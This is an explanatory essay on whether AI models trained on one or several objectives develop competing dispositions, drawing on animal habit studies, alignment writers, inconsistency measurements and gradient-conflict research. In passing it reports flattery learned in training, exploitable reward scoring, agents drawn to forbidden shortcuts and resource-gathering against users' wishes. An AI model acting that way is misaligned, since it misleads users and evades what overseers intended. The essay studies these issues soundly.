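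Before the test, each mouse could drink freely for 45 minutes. On one day it got the flavour it had been working for, and on another day the other flavour, to control for general fullness. The mouse then had ten minutes with the lever but no drinks, so it couldn't learn anything new about what pressing did. Mice with two days of training pressed much less after filling up on their own flavour. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in 10,000. Mice with seven days of training showed no reliable difference.

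In a second test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the 20-second wait. The mice with less training soon pressed less. Those with more training kept pressing, so they got fewer drinks.

Manusky and colleagues also silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that habits depend on, in some of 39 mice. With this region silenced, even mice with seven days of training pressed less for a flavour they had just had their fill of. They could evidently still act on what they wanted, but the habit had been overriding that ability. The planning process may start only when the habit is blocked, so this doesn't prove that both were active at once. It does show that longer training with the same reward can enable one process to override another.

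The mice's reward wasn't strictly a single signal, because a drink affects the brain first through the mouth and later through the gut. But the two groups worked for the same drinks, and the habit appeared only after more training.

It has been much harder to show the same effect in people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which people kept pressing a key for a food they had eaten their fill of if they had trained for three days, but not if they had trained for one. Three later studies couldn't reproduce the result. One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* by de Wit and colleagues, reports five failed attempts to induce habits. In the other two, most participants hardly adjusted their behaviour after either amount of training, and the researchers suggested that a single day was enough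 to form a habit.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, or wanted to save it for later. They replaced food with money and made one of the two outcomes a loss. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training made no difference, and most participants in both groups adjusted to the change. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the change.

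People may still form such habits and usually keep them in check. The same paper describes experiments in which participants responded out of habit when they had to answer quickly, but followed their goals when they had more time. A tendency that people suppress only when they have time to think resembles the dieter's craving much more than an unopposed habit does.

### Weakness of will in a machine

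Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applies the contrast between reflexes and plans to AI. He suggests that in people the "I" that exerts willpower may be the planning part of the mind, which struggles against simpler instincts. Which side wins depends partly on fixed rules and partly on how much reinforcement each has earned in the past.

Alexander argues that gradient descent could produce the same arrangement. Training first gives a network quick, reflex-like tricks, and some of these later combine into a planner on top of the old reflexes. At first the planner is worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system learns to rely mainly on the reflexes. Further training gives the planner more control as it improves, but at any given stage the reflexes may still override it in some situations, so such an AI could suffer from weakness of will.

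Reflexes could plausibly develop before planning because a reflex needs only a connection between an input and an action, and even a weak connection can earn some reward. A planner has to predict outcomes, compare them and act on the comparison, and a system that can do only some of this may earn no reward. But Alexander gives no measurements and relies on theoretical work about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal.

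Studies of animals give mixed support for Alexander's order. The mice went in the opposite direction, from planning to habit. The rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* were insensitive to devaluation at the start of training, sensitive in the middle and insensitive again later, so only the early part fits. The animals are also not a close match for an untrained network, because their brains could probably plan before training began. The experiments show how control over one task shifts, whereas Alexander describes how the ability to plan first arises.

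Language models may also reverse the order, because before any training with rewards they learn from text that includes descriptions of plans and their consequences. Such a model might be able to plan first and pick up reflexes later, when the same shortcut keeps earning reward, which would make it more like the mice.

But the argument doesn't depend on the order, since habits overrode goals in the mice even though the habits came second. It requires only that a network contain both, and that training not always give control to the better one. The second condition seems easy to meet. Suppose that in some rare situation a reflex earns an average reward of 0.9, while the planner earns 0.6 early in training and 0.95 later. Relying on the reflex is better at first. Switching to the planner later would gain 0.05, but if the situation comes up once in a thousand episodes, the average gain is only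 0.00005 per episode. Training then creates very little pressure to switch, and none if the situation never comes up.

Even then, letting a reflex take control isn't necessarily weakness of will. If the network settles on the reflex before any planning, it has a bad habit but no inner conflict. In weakness of will, the planner reaches a different conclusion but the reflex overrides it. This is quite possible in an ordinary neural network, because every part runs on every input, so a planner and a reflex could both influence the same output. One recorded case, in which a Claude model kept resisting a memorised answer, looks rather like this.

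Alexander expects people will probably build single-minded AIs eventually. Shard theory suggests one way this could happen. A shard that plans can keep the agent away from whatever triggers competing shards, which then receive no more reward and may fade. A drinker who avoids bars is using this method, but the alcohol shard is still there when a drink appears. An AI could likewise seem single-minded as long as nothing triggered its old reflexes.

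More training doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict, even though one action usually earns more than another when there is a single reward. Habits had taken over in the mice with more training. During training, the habit and the plan both led the mouse to press the lever, so every drink strengthened the habit. Only training on cases where the two lead to different actions can teach an agent which to follow, and developers can't foresee all of those cases. Giving an AI one reward instead of several would remove one source of inner conflict, but the AI could still have dispositions that led to the same actions throughout training and conflict afterwards.

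## Why training on a single objective might prevent the conflict

A single reward can leave an agent with competing dispositions, but a trained network may still have far less inner conflict than a brain. The two differ in how they learn and what they need, and some of these differences could make conflict rarer or easier to resolve in networks.

### One number for every weight

In an agent with a separate learner for each need, the food learner is trained only to get food, even when the agent as a whole would do better to drink. In an ordinary network, gradient descent adjusts every weight by its effect on a single total score, so no part has its own score to improve at another's expense.

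Suppose two parts of a network contribute amounts a and b to an output, and the right output is 2. The loss is

(a + b − 2)²

and its slope is 2(a + b − 2) for both a and b. When the output is too high, training lowers both. Now suppose instead that each part had its own target for the output, 5 for the first and −1 for the second. At an output of 2, the first part's slope is 2(2 − 5) = −6, so training raises a. The second part's slope is 2(2 + 1) = 6, so training lowers b by the same amount. The output stays at 2 while a keeps growing and b keeps falling. Separate objectives have started an arms race that the shared one doesn't.

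But the shared loss constrains only the sum. It is zero when a and b are both 1, and also when a is 5 and b is −3. The slopes are zero in both cases, so training can leave the two parts opposing each other. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. This would slowly move a and b towards 1, but the effect is usually weak. The cancellation matters most in unfamiliar situations. If a new input doubles a, the output rises from 2 to 7, whereas it would rise only to 3 if a and b had both been 1. Some cancellation is harmless, though, since b may just correct a rough first estimate.

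Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point about motives on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superintelligent AI built with present methods would wipe out humanity. In an answer about why AIs may not pursue the goals they were trained for, they imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks and bright colours. Each of these leads to a red barn, and the behaviour people see in training is a balance between them. If the customer then asks for grey paint, the AI's liking for approval conflicts with its liking for bright colours.

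### Reworking the whole network

Evolution mostly modifies what already exists, so people who learn about nutrition keep their inherited taste for sugar. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same website, evolution could connect that taste to an existing reward system far more easily than it could build in a concept of healthy food.

Gradient descent can change the oldest and newest parts of a network in the same step. If a reflex from early in training starts to reduce reward, training can weaken the reflex itself without having to build something else to restrain it.

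However, training may not be able to reach every possible network even if it can change every weight, because each step starts from the current weights and follows the local slope. Kokotajlo considers what might happen when training rewards something other than what a model is aiming for. One possibility is that training can't find a way from the current weights to better-scoring ones, so the model keeps gaining knowledge and skill while its goals stay the same.

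Training could also work around a goal without removing it. Kokotajlo compares this to an employee who still believes in a cause but has learned not to think about whether the company serves it, because raising the question was stressful. A model could similarly keep a principle but acquire a habit of not applying it. If a user later brought up the principle, both the principle and the habit might become active. In that case, gradient descent would have added a restraint on top of an old motive, much as evolution does.

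### Learning that stops after training

A dieter who gives in and eats the cheese gets a reward, which strengthens the habit. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, so giving in to a disposition doesn't strengthen it. In *Guardian Angel*, Gwern counts frozen weights among the limitations of current chatbots and proposes updating models in real time.

Fixed weights can stop new conflicts from developing, but they don't remove existing ones. The robot with two lights would be just as divided if its connections could no longer change. The mice with more training kept pressing the lever during a ten-minute test in which no drinks arrived. Fixed weights also prevent a disposition from fading the way a person's craving may after a year of resisting it. A model that has overridden a disposition in a million conversations starts the next one with that disposition at full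 strength. Only further training can weaken the disposition, and it could just as well add a new one.

### Needs that grow until something meets them

When an animal overrides a need, the need gets stronger. In the simulation by Dulberg and colleagues, all of the agent's bodily levels fell at every step, so the longer it neglected one, the more pressing that one became. Someone who decides at noon not to eat will find the same decision harder by evening. A language model has no bodily levels that fall while it refuses a request, so a disposition that is overridden once should be overridden again whenever the conditions are the same.

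But a growing deficit requires only feedback, which even very simple systems can have. *Does robust agency require a self* gives the example of a bacterium, which has no nervous system but regulates itself by reducing the difference between its perceived state and a desired one. An AI agent on a long task could have a similar gap. The text it reads before each step may show more failed tests and less time remaining, which could make a forbidden shortcut steadily more attractive.

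Filling a bodily deficit also ends some conflicts, as when a meal removes hunger. An AI's disposition to flatter users might never be satisfied in this way. But many human conflicts, such as the struggle to stop checking one's phone, don't involve a bodily deficit. So bodily deficits explain why some cravings grow, but not why people have competing motives.

### One set of values or many shallow drives

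The absence of an arms race between parts is the most solid of these advantages, but it depends on training pushing consistently in one direction. Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, argues that evolution had no consistent direction. Among certain bacteria, selection first favours making a toxin along with its antidote. Once all the survivors have the antidote, it favours those that stop making the toxin, and then those that stop making the antidote. The bacteria are then unprotected, so the toxin becomes useful again. Because selection has favoured opposite traits at different times, in Sotala's view there is no single thing that evolution selects for.

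According to Sotala, people inherited desires for sex, children, art and much else, and their circumstances determine which ones they emphasise. Developers could instead keep the training criterion constant. Sotala remarks that an AI trained only on something like human values might keep to them more reliably than people do, because it would not have been selected for many competing values. The remark concerns whether an AI would keep its values as it became more capable, and Sotala warns against relying on the analogy with evolution. If the remark is right, though, such an AI should also have fewer sources of inner conflict. Training an AI only on such values would be hard, since current models learn from very mixed material.

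Even a constant objective may not produce a single motive. In a discussion of Sotala's argument, one reader predicted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has a collection of drives for various situations on the board rather than a general desire to win that it reasons from. Sotala expected the same but thought that training would have shaped all of these drives towards winning. Conflicts between these drives would then be about how to win, and would be easy to settle in familiar positions.

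Yudkowsky and Soares are less optimistic about where training leads. They compare a trained model to a squirrel, which hoards nuts without knowing that winter is coming. They argue that gradient descent reinforces whatever most easily improves behaviour right away, as evolution did with the urge to hoard. Their main example is flattery, which training often rewarded. Some models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter users, which persists even when a user is losing touch with reality. A model that had learned to improve people's lives would praise them only when praise was likely to help.

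If Anyone Builds It calls it "fairly likely" that a superintelligence built with gradient descent would pass through a stage of many shallow drives and inherit a mess of goals from it, but treats this as only one way things could get complicated. Flattery by AI models supports the first part of the claim, that training can produce narrow urges. It is weaker evidence of conflict, because a model that flatters is not in conflict unless something in it also favours honesty. The flattery may also reflect a faulty objective, since the people rating the answers liked it.

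Kokotajlo describes how narrow drives could develop even from a good objective. A model might at first gather resources because it has reasoned that they will help with the user's task. Repeating this reasoning every time takes computation, so training gradually favours skipping it. The model then gathers resources for their own sake, even when the user would prefer it didn't.

### Would a more capable AI be more unified?

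A capable agent has a reason to merge its goals. Suppose an agent cares only about goal A at work and only about goal B at home. At work it could give up 1 unit of A for 5 units of B, and at home it could give up 1 unit of B for 5 of A. It refuses both trades, because each would leave it with less of the one thing it cares about at the time. An agent that cared equally about both goals everywhere would make both trades and end up with 4 more units of each. Kokotajlo notes that agents with if-else goals, which change with the situation, can often make gains like these by changing themselves to pursue a weighted compromise between those goals.

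The agent first has to notice what it is missing. Kokotajlo's example is someone who volunteers with activists but never thinks to ask them for advice on an advertising campaign at work, because the person doesn't think about either group's goals while with the other. A more capable agent should make such oversights less often. This argument for unity doesn't depend on how the agent was trained, but the agent must be able to examine and change its own goals, which most agents can do only to a limited extent.

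Unity could also come from one drive prevailing over the rest. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that small accidents in a self-modifying AI's thinking could let an idiosyncratic preference win out over all the others. They don't expect the result to resemble human wisdom. A wise person torn between spite and harmony may tend to choose harmony, but according to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, any tensions in an AI would probably be between much stranger drives.

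Sotala thinks conflict between the parts of a complex mind is a real obstacle, but points out that people and organisations still largely act as if they had unified goals. People also vary a lot in how unified they are. Sotala thinks that trauma makes a person less unified, that therapy and some kinds of meditation can make a person much more unified, and that a designer could build something with the same unifying effect into an artificial mind.

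Some human inconsistency may exist because it was socially useful. Someone whose community punishes a trait benefits from hiding it in company while keeping the desire to express it elsewhere. Sotala expects an AI optimised for one goal to have no such incentive to be inconsistent. But a chatbot that has to give most people an acceptable answer to every question might have nearly as much incentive as people do, because individually acceptable answers can contradict each other.

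A more capable AI also has more parts to coordinate. Sotala imagines an AI that gives most of its attention to a subsystem for developing nanotechnology, which goes on refining theoretical details long after they have stopped being useful. If the other subsystems can't change the AI's priorities, this continues. If they can, each has an incentive to seize control of the priorities and keep it. The right balance between these two risks depends on the environment, so designers would have to find it by trial and error. Evolution set the balance in people the same way, and it still fails in many of them. Sotala concludes that the first superintelligent AI may well be too divided to do anything as complex as taking over the world. But Sotala also thinks AI can become far more unified than people, and that with enough attempts some developer will succeed.

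Kokotajlo's forecast is for a hypothetical AI that does a human research engineer's work ten times faster. Two colleagues also made estimates. One gave if-else compromises and weighted compromises each a 90% chance of featuring prominently, and the other gave each an 80% chance. So all three expected the AI to have mixed goals, although these were guesses. In one mixture Kokotajlo describes, the AI pursues reward in 95% of situations and follows its written principles in the 5% where they are unambiguous. Such an AI would be most prone to inner conflict in borderline cases, where it was unclear whether a principle applied.

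### Measuring inconsistency

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) proposed that more intelligent things behave less coherently, contrary to the idea that intelligence brings unity. Sohl-Dickstein tested this by surveying 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. A commenter suggested that this is because intelligent things act in more varied settings, so their behaviour varies more, whereas an amoeba does too little to look incoherent.

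Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, turned to measurements. They gave models the same problem many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

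One of their experiments used 500 real software problems, with 30 attempts at each and automatic tests to check the code. Suppose a model's code passes one of these tests in 20% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 0.8, made up of a squared bias of 0.8² = 0.64 and a variance of 0.16, so variance is 20% of the error. If the code passes in 80% of attempts, the error falls to 0.2 and the squared bias to 0.04, but the variance is still 0.16, which is now 80% of the error.

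The other tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 5,700 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions on topics such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were strong in the summer of 2025 but are now far behind the best. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

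| What changed | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose across all tasks |
| Larger model, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger model, hardest questions | Mostly level or rising, with a lot of noise |
| Larger network imitating the step-by-step program | Rose |
| Larger reasoning budget set by the user | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | Fell |

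The most robust result is that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent, so the question's difficulty can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a long argument may make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one.

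The evidence on how model size affects inconsistency is mixed. RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that in the Gemma 3 family of models, inconsistency on general-knowledge questions fell as the models got larger in four of five difficulty groups and rose slightly in the hardest. Hägele and colleagues themselves now say that inconsistency is not consistently related to intelligence.

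Some of the rise on hard questions may occur because larger models get more of them right. A small model that always gives the same wrong answer has no variance. If a larger model gets the question right half the time, variance makes up half of its error on a simple right-or-wrong score, although it is the better model. The effect of longer reasoning needs a different explanation, because accuracy generally fell on the questions that models reasoned about longest.

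### Whether inconsistency is conflict

The abstract in the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" for what the paper measured, and the later version of the paper changes this to "error-incoherence". In reply to criticism, one of the researchers said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. A comment on RobertM's critique describes another kind of incoherence, closer to inner conflict, in which the parts of a mind are poorly coordinated and the mind could do better by rearranging them.

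Inner conflict and variable behavior can each occur without the other. In the example from Laroche and colleagues, the agent waits forever because its two learners have opposing goals. It does the same thing every time, so all of its error is bias. A shopper who tosses a coin to choose between two cheeses may make highly variable choices without any inner conflict.

Averaging a model's answers reduces their variance but changes nothing inside the model, so any conflict in it would be just as strong. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. For the code that passes a test 80% of the time, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04, and its share of the error from 80% to 50%.

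We can learn a lot from the small networks about how errors build up over a long sequence of steps, but very little about whether training on one objective leaves an agent with competing motives. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right goal faster than learning to pursue it reliably. But the networks always chose their most probable next step, so they never made different choices from the same position. The variance came from 4,096 different starting points. RobertM adds that the smaller networks went wrong because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else.

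One result does resemble conflict. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. The model may have had two dispositions of nearly equal strength, like the robot with both lights on, or it may have had no settled disposition. Repeated attempts can't show which, because each one records only the final answer.

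The study came closest to looking for conflict within a single attempt when it counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, as a possible sign that the model was reversing an earlier step. The count had no clear relationship with inconsistency on the science questions, but on the general-knowledge questions, errors were less consistent where "Wait" was more frequent. However, "Wait" can just as easily introduce a routine check. A test for conflict would have to track which answer the model is leaning towards as it reasons, and check whether a rejected answer keeps returning.

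## How mixed data and many reward environments pull on the same weights

Current training may not push a language model's weights in one consistent direction. Developers train the model in several stages, on very different kinds of text, examples and rewards, and nearly every stage changes the same weights.

### The stages of training

Training begins with text prediction. At each point in a huge body of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the same weights to lower this loss on physics textbooks, forum arguments and computer programs.

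In supervised fine-tuning, developers then collect answers of the kind they want and train the model on them with the same loss. NVIDIA used more than 7 million such examples for the model it describes in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

After that, the model learns from rewards for its own answers. NVIDIA trained this model in 21 reward environments, which covered maths, code, science, long documents, puzzles, chat, safety and software tool use. Scoring differs between environments. A program can check a maths answer, and tests can check code, but open-ended requests are harder to score. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) point out in *CARE-RL* that open-ended requests also need different rules from one another, since a story is best judged as a whole and a travel plan by whether it keeps to the budget and schedule. For such requests, developers often use preference rewards, which come from a second model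 trained on people's choices between answers. NVIDIA used preference rewards alongside the other environments and again in a separate final stage.

At each step of the main reinforcement learning stage, the model received 256 prompts from the whole mixture and wrote 16 answers to each. All 4,096 answers contributed to a single change in the weights. NVIDIA reports that training on all the environments at once gave stable gains, while training on one led to severe losses on other benchmarks. It kept this method for a larger model, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) also reports that mixing environments within each batch raised the average task completion rate, most of all in the hardest environments.

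The number of environments has grown quickly. *Avalon-M1* (November 2026) describes training on 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks. Each environment's share of the training changes along the way, with priority for those where the model is making progress. Nearly all the environments the developers took from public sources had problems at first, including scoring that the model could exploit.

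NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives two examples of one kind of training undoing another. The first occurred during text-prediction training. A stage on software engineering material damaged the model's ability to handle very long texts, and its score on one test of this ability fell to 33.5. A short extra stage brought the score back up to 81.0.

The second example comes from the end of training, when NVIDIA made specialist versions of the model to act as teachers and then trained one student to imitate them all. In the first round, 35% of the prompts went to the teacher for agent tasks, 25% to the reasoning teacher, 20% to the teacher for chat and similar skills, and 15% to the teacher for using tools on images. The last 5% went to a frozen copy of the student, which discouraged the student from drifting. Some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then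 fell, while others were still rising. NVIDIA therefore concentrated on the fast-improving skills in the first round and on the slower ones in a second.

### How many rewards become one update

The environments score answers on different scales, so developers need a way to make the scores comparable. NVIDIA and most of the studies discussed below use a method called GRPO, which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt:

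advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, and training uses these advantages in place of the raw rewards. If a preference model scores four answers to a chat request 7, 5, 5 and 5, the advantages are the same.

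Leaving that rescaling aside, the training objective is a weighted sum:

total = p₁ × (average maths reward on maths prompts) + p₂ × (average chat reward on chat prompts) + …

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two kinds of prompt. This is scalarisation, but of a different kind from the one in the simulated animals. When a hungry and thirsty animal drank, one formula covered both needs, and the drink changed the total. When a model answers a maths problem, the chat reward usually plays no part. The two rewards affect each other only because both change the same weights.

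### When two gradients conflict

Each task has a gradient, which gives the change in the weights that would improve that task fastest. Take a network with only two weights. Task 1 would gain most from a change of (2, 1), which raises the first weight by 2 and the second by 1. Task 2 would gain most from (−1, 1). To compare the two, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1

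This is the dot product, and gradients are usually said to conflict when it is negative. A small step along one task's gradient then makes the other task worse. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine, here −1/√10, or about −0.32. The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles, and −1 for gradients in opposite directions.

Ordinary training adds the two tasks' gradients and changes the weights by the sum, (1, 2). This step helps both tasks even though their gradients conflict. The dot product of the step with a task's gradient measures how much that task improves, which is 4 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. Following only its own gradient, task 1 would have improved by 5 and task 2 by 2, so each improves by 1 less because of the other.

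Task 2 does worse if task 1 has a much larger gradient. Tripling task 1's gradient to (6, 3) makes the sum (5, 4), and task 2's improvement falls to −1, so the combined step now harms it.

A technique called gradient surgery removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. If g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients and their dot product is negative,

new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) × g₂

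and the same formula with the tasks swapped gives the new g₂. In the example, g₁ becomes (2, 1) + ½ × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5), and g₂ becomes (−1, 1) + ⅕ × (2, 1) = (−0.6, 1.2). Their sum is (0.9, 2.7), which improves task 1 by 4.5 and task 2 by 1.8. Part of this gain comes from taking a longer step. If we shorten the step to the length of the plain sum, the improvements are about 3.5 and 1.4, so surgery mainly shifts some of the benefit from task 1 to task 2.

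### Evidence that tasks interfere

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, tested how training on maths and training on chat affect each other in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The maths reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a preference model scored the chat. The researchers found frequent gradient conflicts between the two tasks.

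Cai and colleagues first trained Qwen on one task after the other. The model that learned maths and then chat finished 9.6 points below a chat-only model on the chat benchmarks. In the reverse order, the model finished only 1.3 points below a maths-only model on maths. They attribute the difference to how varied the model's answers are. Maths training usually makes the answers less varied, so the model has fewer alternatives to try when chat training begins. Chat training makes them more varied, which helps with maths later.

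The training order affected the two models very differently. Qwen scored higher on chat when maths came last (41.0) than when chat did (38.3). Llama's chat score was 31.0 when chat came last but −0.1 when maths did (one of the chat benchmarks allows negative scores). These inconsistent results make it hard to say in general how much one kind of training damages another.

Mixing the tasks in every batch did not solve the problem. Even when 90% of the prompts were maths, the model still performed worse than one trained on maths alone. Cai and colleagues then applied gradient surgery separately within each block of the network's layers. This raised the average score across all benchmarks by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen, compared with plain mixing.

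Those gains are good evidence that the conflicts mattered, but they are uneven. Nearly all of Qwen's improvement in chat came from one benchmark, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Llama's maths score fell slightly. Surgery on the whole network at once scored only 0.1 points below surgery by module for Llama and 0.7 points below for Qwen. *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the module-level method on two newer models. It beat plain mixing on the larger model but did worse on the smaller one, mainly because the coding score dropped from 21% to 9%.

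### Evidence that tasks help each other

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports much less interference. Its researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, separately and together. On AIME'25, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the jointly trained model scored 73.4% and the maths-only model 70.4%. The joint model had more training steps, 1,000 against 400, but only about a quarter of its prompts were maths, so it trained on fewer maths problems. Training on instruction following alone raised the same score from 51.3% to 60.5%.

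Joint training helped on some problems and hurt on others, which the average doesn't show. The paper counts 16 problems on which it helped and 11 on which it hurt, although the paper's figures for each problem show 12 that improved, 9 that got worse and 9 that didn't change. The model attempted each problem 64 times, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. But four problems improved by more than 20 points, including one that went from 5% to 55%, and two got worse by more than 20, including one that fell from 81% to 58%.

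Joint training also damaged a skill that none of the rewards measured. Each model was asked to judge whether its own reasoning, shown without the final answer, was good enough to support a correct answer. The average score for these judgements fell from 83.3 before reinforcement learning to 58.1 after joint training, lower than for any model trained on one domain. Developers can therefore miss interference if they look only at benchmarks for the tasks they trained on.

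Training on examples may cause more interference between tasks than training on rewards. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths, science, logic and code in turn. Learning from examples lowered its average score by 23.1% and its logic score from 31% to 9%, while learning from rewards raised its average score by 24.9%. Mixing the examples from all four subjects together avoided the collapse.

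Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to the advantages in GRPO. The advantages for any one prompt add up to zero, as 1.73 and three times −0.58 do, apart from rounding. If all four answers would push a weight equally in the same direction, those pushes cancel, and only the differences between the answers change the model. Training on examples has no such cancellation, because there is a single target answer. In their experiment, the total change in the weights was over 200 times larger with examples than with rewards. The changes for different tasks overlapped and sometimes pointed in opposite directions with examples, but were almost exactly at right angles with rewards.

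These studies seem to disagree about whether rewards for different tasks interfere, but they tested different tasks. Zhu and colleagues used four kinds of reasoning problem, and every task in *To Mix or To Merge* had answers that a program could check. Cai and colleagues combined maths with open-ended chat, where a good answer looks very different. Interference may therefore depend on how much the required behaviour differs between tasks. *RISED* (2026), which reviews several such studies, notes that mixed training can match separate specialist models and that ordering the training stages carefully reduces interference, although some drift in the model's abilities remains.

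All these models are much smaller than NVIDIA's, which has 120 billion weights. A larger network has more room to keep tasks separate, so the same conflict may do less damage there.

### Where the interference sits

Two studies from 2026 found that tasks interfere with each other even when their gradients are at right angles, so conflicting gradients can't be the whole explanation.

In June, a team at Tianjin University and Baidu trained a model with 4 billion weights on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) reports that the model's maths score reached 66.5 after the maths stage, fell to 59.9 after question answering and ended at 57.7. Yet when the team trained on all four tasks together, the cosine similarity between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero across the network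 as a whole.

Two tasks' gradients can conflict on some weights even when the cosine between them is zero. If one gradient is (1, 1) and the other is (1, −1), their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, but they are equal for the first weight and opposite for the second. Ding and colleagues found this kind of pattern in their model, where the gradients for maths and question answering conflicted in some modules and agreed in others.

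Training on maths and question answering mostly changed different neurons, the small computing units inside the network, but the two tasks used many of the same ones. The researchers listed the 10% of neurons in each layer that were most active during each task. For maths and question answering, the neurons on both lists made up 51.5% of all the neurons on either, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Creative writing shared far fewer active neurons with maths, and training on it harmed maths less. Training on question answering seems to have harmed maths by changing a small number of neurons that maths also depended on.

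Question answering did more harm than creative writing, even though it is more like maths. This complicates the idea that interference comes from tasks with very different answers. Similar tasks use the same parts of a network, so training on one can easily help or harm the other.

The damage was easy to repair. A short return to maths training raised the score from 57.7 to 66.0 and barely affected the other tasks. The researchers also took the model as it was after question-answering training and reset a selected tenth or so of its units to their earlier values. This restored 57% of the lost maths performance without any further training. Because the skill came back so easily, it was probably never erased. Ding and colleagues trained each model only once, so their smaller differences may be chance.

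In September, Lin and colleagues looked at pairs of consecutive training steps, first on maths and then on chat, and measured how much the chat step damaged maths performance. Better-aligned gradients were only weakly associated with less damage (correlation −0.19). The damage correlated more strongly, at 0.40, with how far the chat step raised the probabilities of tokens that the maths step had just lowered. The plausible range for that second correlation ran from 0.05 to 0.69, so the evidence is modest. It suggests that training on one task can undo training on another from one step to the next, even when their gradients look compatible at any single moment.

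Methods that target such interference bring modest gains. Zhang and colleagues train a model on instruction following, chat and maths in sequence. At every step, if part of the weight update would reverse what an earlier stage taught, they shrink that part to a fifth of its size. Their complete system, which also includes a new way of scoring open-ended answers, beat the best alternative by about one point.

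### Why conflicting gradients need not mean inner conflict

All this evidence is about training, but inner conflict happens in an agent while it acts. A model whose maths score has dropped by nine points may simply be worse at maths. The drop doesn't mean that part of the model still favours the right answer and is overridden by another part.

Two tasks' gradients can point in exactly opposite directions during training even if the trained model has no inner conflict. Suppose a network has one weight, w, which is also its output. The loss is (w − 1)² on maths prompts and (w − 5)² on chat prompts, and the two are equally common. The sum of the losses is lowest at w = 3, where the gradient is 2(3 − 1) = 4 for maths and 2(3 − 5) = −4 for chat. These add up to zero, so training stops, even though a lower w would reduce the maths loss and a higher w would reduce the chat loss. The finished network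 outputs 3 for every prompt, and nothing in it pushes the output towards 1 or 5.

In the same way, if one partner prefers 18 degrees and the other prefers 22, they may set their thermostat to 20, but the thermostat doesn't contain their disagreement. A gradient describes how training would change a network, and no program calculates gradients when someone uses the finished model.

Conversely, competing dispositions can develop without any gradient conflict. The robot with two levers had separate connections for its red and blue lights, and trials with one light never changed the connections for the other. The dot product of the two gradients was therefore zero throughout training, yet the two tendencies clashed when both lights came on.

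Measurements of gradient conflict are therefore not a reliable indicator of inner conflict. They are still relevant to the third premise of the argument about AI, because a single objective can't guarantee a unified result if its parts often push the weights in different directions.

### Separate situations

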